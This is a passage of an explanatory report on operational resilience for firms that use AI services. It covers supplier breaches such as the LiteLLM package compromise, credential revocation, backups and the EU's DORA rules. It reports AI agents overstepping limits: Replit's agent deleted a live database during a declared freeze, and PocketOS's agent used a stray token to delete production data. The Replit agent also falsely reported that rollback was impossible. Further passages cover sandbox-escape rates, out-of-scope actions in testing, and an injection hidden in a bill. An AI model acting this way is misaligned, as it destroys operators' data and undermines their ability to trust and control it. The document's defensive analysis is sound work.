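Customers were safe if they used LiteLLM's hosted service or its official server image, which specifies exact versions of the packages it needs. Those who let their systems install the newest version were at risk. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were set up this way. Hnyk also found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions to be installed. An insurer could therefore have installed LiteLLM as part of a toolkit for building agents, without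 choosing it as a gateway or listing it in an inventory.

One confirmed victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It told Fortune (2026) that it had suffered a breach, which may have exposed company and user data. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately answer The Record's questions about that claim.

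LiteLLM was itself the victim of a compromised supplier. In *Security Townhall Updates*, its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while preparing releases. They believe that a compromised copy of the scanner read the credentials LiteLLM used to publish its packages. Those credentials were permanent, and every step of the release process could read them. LiteLLM has begun to replace them with short-lived ones. According to PyPI, an attacker can keep a stolen long-lived token and use it much later, but has to use a short-lived one immediately.

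### A gateway holds every provider's keys

The gateway that makes it easier to replace a provider also needs a working key for each provider. An insurer that added a second and third provider to protect against outages may therefore have put all three keys on one machine.

Removing the gateway would not necessarily be safer. Suppose 12 applications use three providers each. With direct connections, the insurer has up to 36 keys in 12 places, and replacing them all could take days. A gateway keeps three provider keys in one place, where the insurer can replace them in minutes, and each application holds only a gateway key. An attacker who breaks into one application therefore gets less than they would with direct connections, but one who breaks into the gateway gets everything it holds. A gateway is still a reasonable choice for most organisations if they protect it more carefully than an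 ordinary application.

The insurer can set a spending limit on each provider key and keep unrelated credentials, above all the bank token, off the gateway's machine. It should also have a spare key for connecting directly to one provider, stored where the gateway cannot read it. If the spare key is in the gateway's environment variables, a thief will take it with the others, and the insurer will have to revoke both its primary and backup keys.

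On 20 April 2026, LiteLLM's maintainers disclosed a separate flaw that allowed attackers to read the gateway server's database. Within days, attackers had used it to reach tables of sensitive information, according to SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*.

The two incidents call for opposite update habits. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a wait of, for example, three days before installing any new version. Even a one-day wait would have avoided the malicious packages in March, but waiting to install the repaired version in April would have left the gateway open to attack. PyPI therefore recommends exempting security fixes, as some automatic update tools already do. The insurer then needs someone to watch for security notices, because a cooldown without that exemption also delays the most urgent updates.

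### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share open-weight models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an intrusion into part of its production systems. The company had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and tokens and had begun to replace others as a precaution. It recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. It was still assessing whether the intruder had obtained data from customers or partners, and promised to contact those affected.

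Because Hugging Face left this step to users, programs that used a stored token to download models could keep running. But any stolen user token would also keep working until its owner replaced it. An insurer might never think to replace a token in an old test script, which is a good reason to list even minor credentials in the inventory.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets, and verified that its own published software was clean. An insurer that downloaded its reserve model from the platform can also check its copy. If it recorded a cryptographic hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes when the file does) at the time of the download, it can recalculate the hashes and compare them. A match shows that the copy hasn't changed since then. The file may already have been compromised when it was downloaded, so the insurer should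 also compare its hashes with the ones the model's developer published.

### What to do when a supplier is compromised

Suppose the company that provides the insurer's website chat announces a break-in. The chat software can read the claims database and send email from the insurer's account.

The insurer should first disconnect the supplier from its own side, because it cannot rely on a compromised company to do this. Cloudflare disabled the account that Drift used and removed Salesloft's software and browser extensions from its systems. Deleting the account at this stage might have erased the list of its permissions. The insurer should also stop any software that would restore the connection automatically.

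The insurer then revokes the refresh tokens and access tokens, changes the client secret if it controls one, ends open sessions, and cancels each API key at the company that issued it. In a routine replacement, staff create the new key first and cancel the old one after the switch. In an emergency, that overlap gives a thief more time, so staff have to cancel the old key first if the credential is dangerous. If the compromised supplier is the gateway, the insurer should revoke all the provider keys together. If the insurer cancels only one, the gateway may treat the errors as an outage and switch to the next provider with another stolen key.

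The insurer should next copy the logs before their normal deletion date, which one person can start while another revokes credentials. Larsen and colleagues recommended checking which queries the Drift connection had run and comparing its network addresses with the attacker's, and also suggested asking Salesforce for the exact queries. The period to search may grow as the investigation proceeds. Salesloft first gave customers dates in August and only later traced the intrusion back to March. An insurer that kept logs for 90 days would already have lost the first two months of that period when the August notice arrived.

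The insurer can use the logs to work out what the attacker could have copied, and then has to search that material for more secrets. Cloudflare wrote tools that looked for the known patterns of its own tokens and for strings that seemed too random to be ordinary text. Larsen and colleagues also suggested simpler searches for words such as "password" and "secret" and for the four letters that begin a long-term AWS key. The insurer should revoke whatever it finds, starting with the credentials that can move money or open other systems. It also has to warn customers and partners about secrets that only they can revoke.

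This search should include support tickets that the insurer's staff have sent to other suppliers. Cloudflare recommended this to all organisations, since a ticket from years ago may contain a key that still works.

New credentials should grant less access than the ones they replace. A chat tool that opens new claims may not need to read existing ones, and it rarely needs an administrator's account. The insurer can also limit the new credential to the supplier's network addresses and give it an expiry date.

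Cloudflare went further and now replaces secrets weekly for services connected to Salesforce. The attacker had access to Cloudflare's account for about 4.5 days before exporting the data, so a weekly replacement would have had roughly a 65% chance (4.5 ÷ 7) of happening in that time. It would have stopped the theft only if the attacker could not also get the new secret from Drift. An attacker who expected weekly changes might also have copied the data on the first day.

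### When to reconnect

In the Drift case, Salesloft and Salesforce used very different standards for reconnecting. Salesloft asked customers to reconnect on 20 August, the day it detected the problem. In September, Salesforce waited until Mandiant had examined Salesloft's main platform and verified that it was separate from Drift. Salesforce then reconnected the main platform but kept Drift disabled until further notice, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Salesforce's approach was much safer, and it let the unaffected product return before the compromised one.

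The insurer could require all of the following before it reconnects a supplier:

- the supplier has explained how the attacker got in and has closed that route
- an outside investigator has found no sign that the attacker is still there
- the supplier has replaced its own credentials, including those it used to build and publish software
- the insurer has issued new, narrower credentials and has confirmed that the old ones fail
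- someone at the insurer watches the connection for unusual exports or logins, and can cut it again

LiteLLM met much of this standard within a week. It replaced its publishing credentials, brought in Mandiant, and had an outside firm, Veria Labs, review its last 20 versions. On 30 March it released version 1.83.0 through a rebuilt release process. It also published hashes of its earlier versions so that users could check their copies. But the investigation was still open at that point, and the flaw disclosed in April was unrelated to the March attack. Meeting these conditions shows that a supplier has dealt with one intrusion, but its product may still have other weaknesses.

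If a supplier refuses to share its investigator's report, the insurer could reconnect only the functions that expose little data, such as a chat window that answers general questions and cannot access claims.

### The cost of revoking quickly

On 28 August, Salesforce disabled all of Salesloft's connections, including the one to its main platform, which showed no evidence of compromise. That connection stayed down for ten days. According to Clari/Salesloft, users could still send emails, make calls and import contacts from files, but their work no longer appeared in Salesforce, and sales forecasts were unavailable or out of date. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) explains that the two systems' records no longer matched, so each customer had to reconcile them before synchronisation could resume.

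Mandiant later found only limited reconnaissance in the main platform, so Salesforce could probably have left it connected. But disconnecting it was reasonable at the time, because Google had just confirmed that the theft went beyond Salesforce tokens and nobody had yet verified that the two products were separate.

The insurer can make a similar judgement for each credential. Assume that stopping the payment agent costs £1,000 an hour in delays, while a thief with its bank token could take £50,000 an hour. If *p* is the chance that a thief has the token, immediate revocation is worth its cost when:

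*p* × £50,000 > £1,000, or *p* > 2%

After a confirmed break-in at a company that held the token, the chance is almost certainly higher than that. Another key might only be able to request claim summaries, with a spending limit of £200 an hour. If cancelling that key would stop the whole claims desk at a cost of £3,000 an hour, the insurer should spend an hour setting up a replacement first, even if it is sure the key has been stolen. This is true only if the key gives no access to stored documents.

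An hourly rate is less suited to measuring the harm from stolen data. The attacker copied Cloudflare's support cases in minutes, and revoking the token afterwards could not undo the loss. Customers rarely know whether their data has already been copied, so it is safer to assume that it has not and immediately revoke any credential that can read sensitive records.

Preparation lowers the cost of acting early. If replacing the summary key takes five minutes instead of an hour, the outage costs £250 instead of £3,000, so the insurer can justify revoking the key on weaker suspicion. It can practise by replacing one live credential each month without warning the team that uses it, and timing how long it takes for work to resume.

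## Agents with more authority than intended: the Replit and PocketOS database deletions

A company's own agent can do as much damage as a thief with the same credentials. In July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted the live databases of two small companies that had not asked them to delete anything. Both companies eventually got their data back, but each had reason to believe for a while that it was gone.

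### Replit, July 2025

Replit's coding agent writes and runs an app from a user's descriptions. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it to build an app for the community. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held its live data. According to SaaStr, the database had records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

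Lemkin had declared what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze", during which the agent was supposed to change nothing. SaaStr reports eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent ran the destructive commands anyway, after some of its database queries returned no results.

The Replit agent could delete the live database because the app used one database for both development and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. SaaStr's team had assumed there were two. Replit also had no way to enforce a code freeze, so the freeze existed only as text in the conversation with the agent.

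The agent then wrongly reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. The engineer Jack Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback against the agent's advice and recovered the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. Within days, the company began giving each app separate development and production databases. It later added a read-only planning mode, which Tessl describes. In October, Palmer (2025) announced that Replit would keep deleted databases for seven days.

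According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can currently read live data through a read replica, a copy it cannot change. It can still change the structure of the development database, and those changes reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any changes that could remove data and asks for approval, but a user who approves without reading can still lose a table. The page also explains how to check for an older set-up in which development and production share a database.

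### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, writes that on Friday 24 April 2026 a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system. The agent found a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

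The agent looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single request, which deleted the production database and the backups attached to the same volume. Crane says this took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. He writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputes part of this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that the set-up process made it easiest to create one with access to the whole account. But none of the tokens he describes was limited to managing domains, so a token for the production environment alone could presumably still have deleted the production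 database.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Cooper said the company keeps customers' backups and its own disaster backups, but did not say which his team used. Abdelwahab adds that the disaster backups are offsite, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable.

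Most of the delay therefore came before anyone started the restoration. By then Crane's post was spreading widely, and it had 6.8 million views within days. When another customer lost a volume on 13 April, an employee replied in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. A customer planning for recovery at that time could not have counted on the copy that was used to restore PocketOS's data.

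Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway extended this soft delete to its API and delayed the deletion of backups (Railway, 2026). Abdelwahab promised to review how customers choose a token's access. He also recommended Railway's own connection for AI tools, saying its fixed set of tools means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent can use a permitted tool on the wrong target. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* found no public response from Cursor or Anthropic, so most of what is known about the failure of Cursor's safeguards comes from Crane.

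### Where the extra authority comes from

Replit's platform had given its agent write access to live data, which was more authority than the agent needed. This is the simplest kind of excess authority, and an administrator can find it by reading the agent's permissions.

Nobody had given PocketOS's agent the Railway token, but the agent could read the file that contained it, so a review of the agent's permissions would not have revealed the danger. An agent on a developer's computer can often read whatever the developer can, including old scripts and settings files. The insurer should therefore search each agent's machine for credentials, as an intruder would, and remove those the agent does not need. The dependency inventory should also record what each credential can do, which may be much more than its intended purpose. Crane, for example, would have listed the Railway token as a domain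 token, although it could do more than manage domains.

An agent can also pass its authority to another agent. Suppose the payment agent asks a sub-agent, a second agent that handles part of its task, to read a plumber's bill. If the payment agent hands over all its credentials, an instruction hidden in the bill could cause the sub-agent to move money. The sub-agent should get a new credential that lets it read only that file and expires when the task ends.

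Tools cause a similar problem when they log in with their own credentials, which allow more than the agent is meant to do. The insurer might allow an agent only to run reports, but if the reporting tool connects as a database administrator and accepts any command, the agent can use it to delete tables. Before running a command, the tool should check that the agent is allowed to run it. Neither Replit's nor PocketOS's agent is known to have gained its access through a sub-agent.

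An agent's real authority therefore consists of its own permissions, the credentials it can reach and whatever its tools can do for it. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), which publishes security guidance for AI applications, lists tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privilege among the ten main risks for agents. According to The Nexus Guard's *OWASP Just Ranked Agent Identity Abuse as the #3 Risk*, one of OWASP's examples is a privileged agent that shares its full credentials with a less privileged one.

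### Why an instruction is not a permission boundary

When an agent sends a database a command to delete a table, the database checks the credential that comes with the command. It doesn't receive the agent's prompt, so if the credential allows deletion, the database deletes the table even if the prompt repeatedly forbids it.

The prompt only affects which requests the model is likely to make. The model reads its instructions together with the user's messages, opened files and error messages, so a rule from the start of a long task may have little influence by the end. The model may also try to follow the rule but be wrong about the facts. At PocketOS, the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

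Crane presents this explanation as a confession, but the agent generated it after the deletion, when asked a question, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. It shows that the model could recite the rules. Cursor's standing instructions barred it from running destructive commands unless the user asked, and Crane's project had safety rules too.

Even a model that nearly always obeys will break a rule if it has enough opportunities. An agent that takes 500 actions a day and breaks a rule once in 10,000 actions will break one about every 20 days. If the agent's credential doesn't allow deletions, the database will refuse any delete request the agent sends.

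Instructions are still worth writing because they make mistakes rarer. Limits built into the agent's own software can also fail. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction but ran more commands. A member of Cursor's staff blamed a bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent to planning. A limit enforced by the database or the bank would have held despite that bug, because it does not depend on the agent's software.

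### How often models use access they were not given

Anthropic tests its models for behavior close to what happened at PocketOS. It puts them in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment) and counts how often they use credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in the November 2026 results, Mythos 5.2 did this in about 3% of scenarios, roughly the same as Opus 5.5, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

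This is a large improvement, but the figure does not show how the model behaves in ordinary work. It would be too high for ordinary work because the tests offer temptations that most tasks lack. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and if it behaves better when it suspects a test, the figure would be too low. If the rate held in ordinary work, an agent that found a stray credential once a week would use one or two a year.

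The UK AI Security Institute also tested Mythos 5, giving it a hacking challenge on a simulated network with internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Few companies run agents under those conditions. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, and any company testing an agent can take the same precaution.

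Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less severe cases, including some from the company's own use of Claude. In one group, Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, but some cases involved US government websites. Planners should assume that even current models will occasionally use credentials they find.

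### How to stop an agent

Suppose that at ten past three in the morning an alert shows the insurer's payment agent sending money to accounts that match no claim. The duty engineer could work through these steps:

1. Halt the task. The engineer stops the program that runs the agent and anything that would restart it, such as a scheduler or the gateway's failover. Typing "stop" into the conversation is not enough, because that is another instruction the model may not follow.
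2. Suspend the agent's identity. Disabling its account prevents it from getting new credentials. This is easy if the agent has an account of its own, as Auth0, a company that sells login software, recommends. If it borrows a claims handler's login, the engineer has to lock the handler out as well.
3. Revoke its credentials and the authority it has passed on. Access tokens can outlive a disabled account. The engineer also has to cancel any keys that the agent found, created or gave to sub-agents. At PocketOS, disabling the Cursor account would have left the Railway token working.
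4. Cancel queued and scheduled work. The bank may be holding payments for six o'clock, and the mail server may have letters waiting. A soft delete is scheduled work too, and will become permanent unless someone cancels it in time.
5. List the completed actions. The list should come from the records of the bank, the database and the mail server, because the agent's own report may be wrong, as Lemkin's was. It should start well before the alert, since the first wrong payment may have looked normal.
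6. Reverse each action, or compensate for it where reversal is impossible.
7. Restore narrower authority. The agent might return with permission to read claims and prepare payments for a person to send. Someone senior can decide later whether it should pay claims by itself again.

The steps up to cancelling the queue should take minutes, and a script prepared in advance could do most of them at once. If the engineer cannot find where the agent is running, they should revoke the bank token first, because the bank will then refuse the agent's requests wherever they come from.

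Stopping an agent suddenly can leave a task half done. Databases usually undo an unfinished change, but nothing automatically undoes a payment if the agent stopped after sending the money and before marking the claim as paid. The engineer should compare the payment and claims systems before anyone pays the remaining claims by hand.

Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that restoring a checkpoint returns the AI conversation to its earlier state, along with the code and the data. Anyone who wants to keep a record of what the agent did should export the conversation before rolling back.

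### Actions that nobody can take back

Some actions are reversible only for a while, and others are final as soon as the agent takes them.

| What the agent did | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a storage volume | Undo it during the soft-delete period | Restore a separate backup |
| Changed claim records | Discard the change before publishing | Copy the old values from a snapshot |
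| Sent a payment | Cancel it in the bank's queue | Ask for the money back |
| Sent an email | Remove it from the outgoing queue | Send a correction |
| Submitted a form on another organisation's website | Usually nothing | Ask the organisation to withdraw it |
| Showed one customer's file to another | Nothing | Warn the customer and limit further use |

A recipient may refuse to return a payment or may have already spent it. A correction doesn't make people forget the first email, and some will read only one of the two. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Restoring a backup of Anthropic's own systems would not have withdrawn the form.

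Compensation means taking a new action to offset the harm, such as a refund or an apology, but that action can also cause harm. If the insurer's agent wrongly told 300 customers that their claims had failed, an automatic correction might also go to customers whose claims really had failed. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and can make things worse while trying to repair it. A person should therefore approve the corrections, and the agent that caused the problem should not send them.

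Restoring an old backup can leave a database inconsistent with other systems. When PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, newer customers had no account in the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the reconciliation to take weeks. The full recovery on Sunday should have shortened that work, though someone may still have had to merge the recovered records with the bookings people had re-entered on Saturday.

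Payments and messages are hard to take back, so it helps to delay them. The insurer could hold each payment for an hour before sending it to the bank, which would give the duty engineer time to act on an alert. Customers would wait an hour longer for payments that often take days to approve.

### Recovering from a deletion at 14:50

Suppose an online shop takes 12 orders a minute and saves a snapshot, a complete copy of its database, every hour on the hour. At 14:50 an agent deletes the database. The newest snapshot is from 14:00, so the shop loses:

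50 minutes × 12 orders a minute = 600 orders

The number of orders lost depends on when the deletion happens as well as on the snapshot schedule. A deletion at 14:01 would lose 12 orders, and one at 14:59 would lose 708. To lose fewer, the shop could also copy the database's log of changes to another place every five minutes and replay the log on top of the snapshot.

| Copies | Orders lost |
|---|---|
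| Hourly snapshots, plus a log copied every five minutes | Up to 60 |
| Hourly snapshots under separate credentials | 600 |
| One backup at midnight under separate credentials | 10,680 |
| Hourly snapshots that the agent's credential can also delete | Possibly every order ever taken |

The midnight figure assumes that orders arrive at the same rate all night. The last row matters most, because even snapshots taken every minute would not help if the same credential could delete them all. An agent trying to clear space or start afresh might do that. As far as Crane could tell, PocketOS was in this position, since Railway's documentation stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

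To keep the credentials separate, the shop should store its snapshots in another account, ideally with another company, and let the backup software read the database from there. No credential on the agent's machine should open that account, so a second password in the same settings file is not enough. Many storage services also offer a retention lock, which prevents anyone, including an administrator, from deleting a copy before a set date. With a lock, the shop has to pay to store copies it might prefer to delete, and it may have to explain to customers why their deleted data will remain in backups for another month.

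A mistake that nobody notices immediately is harder to repair. Suppose the agent deletes only the existing orders, the shop keeps taking new ones, and a manager discovers the loss at 17:10. The snapshots from 15:00, 16:00 and 17:00 all lack the deleted orders. If staff replace the live database with the 14:00 snapshot, they will also erase the 1,680 orders that arrived after the deletion. They should instead restore the snapshot to a separate database and copy the missing orders across, which limits the loss to the original 600. A shop that keeps snapshots for only 24 hours would have no good copy if the manager noticed two days later.

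Soft delete lets Replit and Railway restore a whole database or volume that someone removed, but a command that empties a table inside a working database does not trigger it.

As part of its recovery exercise, the shop should try to delete a snapshot using each credential the agent can reach. Every attempt should fail, but the snapshot should be a copy made for the test in case one succeeds.

### What the safeguards cost

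According to Auth0, OWASP's guidance supplements least privilege with least agency, which limits how much an agent may do without checking with a person. Checks take people's time, so it matters where an organisation puts them.

If the insurer's agent takes 400 actions a day and a handler spends 15 seconds approving each one, the approvals take 100 minutes a day. The handler will also stop reading the requests. If one request in 5,000 is dangerous, it arrives after about two and a half weeks of pressing "approve" on harmless ones. If the agent asks only before it deletes records, changes permissions or makes an unusual payment, there may be eight requests a day. The handler can then spend two minutes on each, for a total of 16 minutes a day.

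An approval request should describe the consequences in words a person can check. Volume numbers mean little to most people, but "the live customer database, last used one minute ago" would make almost anyone stop. The answer must also come through a channel that the agent cannot use. Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name or confirm by text message or email. But an agent can easily supply a name, and many agents can read email, so a confirmation on the handler's phone is much safer.

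Separate environments require less human attention because nobody has to approve the agent's actions while it works on test data. However, the insurer has to pay for a second database, and some faults will appear only with real claims. The agent also cannot repair a live problem at night unless someone is available to publish the fix. PocketOS already had a staging environment, but the agent could reach a token that worked in both staging and production, so each environment needs its own credentials.

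Giving an agent read-only access to live data, as Replit has chosen to do, is a reasonable compromise for debugging. It stops the agent from deleting data but not from disclosing it, so an insurer whose claims contain medical details might instead give the agent a copy with the names removed.

Short-lived permissions work well against forgotten credentials. If Crane's domain token had expired after an hour, it would have been useless by the time the agent found it. Short-lived permissions do little against an agent that misuses a permission while it is valid, since the deletion took only nine seconds. They can also interrupt work, because a 15-minute permission may expire partway through a 40-minute task. If the agent can renew the permission without asking anyone, the short lifetime protects only against copies left elsewhere.

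Spending limits have to cover the total as well as each payment. With a cap of £500 per claim and no daily cap, a faulty agent could send 200 payments and lose £100,000. If the agent normally pays out £12,000 a day, the insurer might set a daily limit of £15,000 and have the bank enforce it. A similar limit on deletions, such as 20 records an hour, would keep the damage to a small repair instead of the loss of a whole database. But after a storm, genuine claims could use up the £15,000 by 11 a.m., and families would wait for money until the insurer reached someone with the authority to raise the limit.

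## Laws that require an exit plan: the EU's DORA and Data Act

Banks and insurers in the EU have less freedom than a software company to decide that a second provider or a separate backup costs too much. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied since January 2025 to most of the EU's roughly 22,000 financial firms. It requires them to prepare for losing an outside technology supplier and to be able to leave one. The Data Act, which covers customers in every industry, makes it easier to move between cloud services. Neither law guarantees that a provider will keep supplying a model.

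### When a hosted model falls under DORA

DORA regulates the use of information and communication technology (ICT) services, which Article 3 defines as digital and data services provided through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. A model that a bank reaches through an API under a continuing contract fits this definition, whether the bank buys access from the developer or a cloud reseller. If the bank runs an open-weight model itself, the model probably falls outside the definition, because nobody is providing an ongoing service. The bank still has to include that model in its continuity tests, and if it rents the servers, the rental is an ICT service.

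The strictest duties apply when a service supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose disruption would materially harm the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with financial law.

Suppose an EU bank's payment system flags 6,000 payments a day as possible fraud. A hosted model, which the bank buys through AWS, reads each customer's history and releases 5,000 of the payments. Twenty analysts check the other 1,000, at 50 each. The legal test is whether the function the model supports is critical, even if people could do the model's work. Fraud review almost certainly qualifies, because a bank that stopped reviewing suspicious payments would either let fraud through or block thousands of honest customers. A model that only tidied the wording of the analysts' reports would be harder to classify.

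### The register, the contract and the yearly test

Article 28 of DORA requires the bank to keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services, showing which ones support critical or important functions. The bank must report a summary to its supervisor every year, provide the full register on request, and tell the supervisor about any planned contract for a critical function. The register is close to a dependency inventory, but it is organised by contract, so an entry for AWS might not show which company developed the model. The bank should also record the developer and the model version.

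Before signing, the bank must assess concentration under Article 29. It must consider whether the provider would be hard to replace, and whether the bank already relies on the same provider, or a closely connected one, for other critical functions. If the bank keeps its customer records on AWS and buys the model there too, one failure could take away both. The bank must also consider long chains of subcontractors and, for a provider outside the EU, whether the law can be enforced effectively in that country. DORA allows a bank to rely on one model if it has weighed the costs and benefits of the alternatives.

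Article 30 sets minimum contract terms. For a critical function they include:

- notice periods for ending the contract
- the return of the bank's data in an easily accessible format
- a warning from the provider about anything that might seriously affect the service
- rights of inspection for the bank and its supervisor
- an "adequate" transition period, during which the provider continues the service

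The transition period is the closest DORA comes to making a provider keep supplying a customer. It exists only if the provider agrees to it, and a bank that can't get that agreement should not use the service for a critical function. DORA doesn't set a length, so the bank has to work out how long it would need and negotiate for that. The clause is weaker when the bank buys through a reseller such as AWS, which can't keep supplying a model that the developer has withdrawn. The clause also can't override a government order such as the one that removed Fable 5.

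The bank must also be able to end the contract in certain situations, such as a serious breach by the provider or a material change that could alter how the service performs. If the provider began answering the bank's requests with a different model, that might well count as such a change.

Article 11 also requires continuity plans, an impact analysis and tests. The bank has to test its plans at least once a year and after any substantive change to a system that supports a critical function. Replacing the fraud-review model would probably count as such a change, so a bank that has to replace its models every year could need an extra test each time. At all but the smallest firms, the tests must include cyber-attacks and a switch to backup capacity. Article 15 required the regulators who wrote the detailed rules to cover the failure of a supplier, a fall in quality to an unacceptable level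 and, where relevant, political risk in the supplier's country. An export order from Washington is one such risk.

DORA also requires banks to be able to cut access. Under Article 9, a bank must be able to sever its network connections instantly to stop an attack from spreading. When a bank restores a backup on its own systems, Article 12 requires those systems to be physically and logically separate from the source system. This separation would make it much less likely that one credential could delete both the bank's database and its recovery systems.

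### An exit plan for the fraud-review model

The exit plan has to let the bank leave its provider without disrupting its business, breaking its regulatory duties or giving customers a worse service. The plan therefore has to start with how long the bank can manage without a model.

Suppose the bank can bring in 30 trained people from other departments, which gives it 50 reviewers who can check 2,500 payments a day. Its old fixed rules can safely release another 2,500. That leaves 1,000 of the 6,000 flagged payments unreviewed each day. If the bank decides that no more than 3,000 payments should ever be waiting, it can work this way for:

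3,000 ÷ 1,000 = 3 days

A substitute therefore has to be running within three days. A 90-day transition period would be long enough after an ordinary termination, but for a sudden withdrawal the bank needs a model it has already tested and can already buy.

The plan should name that model exactly. If the bank uses a Claude model through AWS, it could name one version of an OpenAI model on Azure, which changes both the developer and the cloud. Both developers are American, so the bank might add an open-weight model on its own servers in case an order covers every US provider. If it picks a Chinese model, it should expect questions, because US and European regulators have been asking banks about Chinese-built models, as well as about AI agents and plans for recovering from cyber-attacks, according to Constantin (2026), in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber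 risks*.

The substitute is harder to test for fraud checks than an ordinary writing tool would be. If one flagged payment in 100 is fraudulent, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten frauds, too few to compare two models. The bank should add several hundred confirmed frauds and score them separately from the honest payments. It also has to replace old cases regularly, because criminals change their methods.

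The table gives the main parts of such a plan. DORA does not set out this list of evidence, but a supervisor could reasonably ask for all of it.

| Part of the plan | What the bank writes down | What a supervisor could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to leave | Notice from the provider, an order against it, a takeover, or quality below a set limit | Monitoring reports and the name of the person who decides |
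| Substitute | The exact model, provider and cloud | A signed contract, capacity limits and test results |
| Interim working | Fixed rules, borrowed staff and the three-day limit | The length of the queue in the last exercise |
| Data | Past cases, prompts and logs | An export that the substitute's software has loaded |
| Closing the old service | Who cancels the keys and has the data deleted | Proof that an old key fails |
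| Cost | Staff time and two services running at once | A budget that senior management has approved |

### Whether the plans would work

Critics say the law mostly produces documents. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* cites Copla, a compliance company, as saying that most institutions think they have met their duty once a contract contains termination rights and a notice period. Copla benefits if banks worry about this, and the article doesn't say how many banks think this way. The argument is still good, because the fraud-review bank could have a contractual right to terminate but no model to move to, and nobody would notice until it tried to leave.

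Article 28 of DORA requires banks to test their exit plans sufficiently and to identify alternatives, so a contract clause alone does not comply. But "sufficiently" has no fixed meaning, and Article 4 lets firms scale the work to their size and risk. The yearly test also leaves a gap, because a bank might satisfy the requirement to switch to backup capacity by moving its software between two datacentres that both send payments to the same AI model.

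Supervisors could close this gap by asking when the bank last ran live fraud reviews on the substitute, and for how long. No supervisor appears to have published results on how well banks' exit plans for AI models work. Until one does, neither critics nor supervisors can show whether the plans are mostly paperwork.

### Which suppliers the EU treats as critical

DORA also gives the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, direct oversight of suppliers that the whole sector depends on. To choose these suppliers under Article 31, they consider how much damage a large failure would do, how important the supplier's customers are to the financial system, how far critical functions rely on the supplier, directly or through subcontractors, and how hard it would be to replace. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party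 providers* (2025) explains that the authorities started from the firms' registers. If banks list only their cloud reseller, the authorities may underestimate how many banks depend on the same AI developer.

On 18 November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them. But Google develops its own models, and the authorities assess a corporate group's services as a whole, so the Gemini models that banks buy through Google Cloud may already fall within the oversight.

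Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. There is no timetable. A supplier can also apply for designation, and the authorities then have six months to decide, so a company that applied in December 2026 could have an answer by June 2027.

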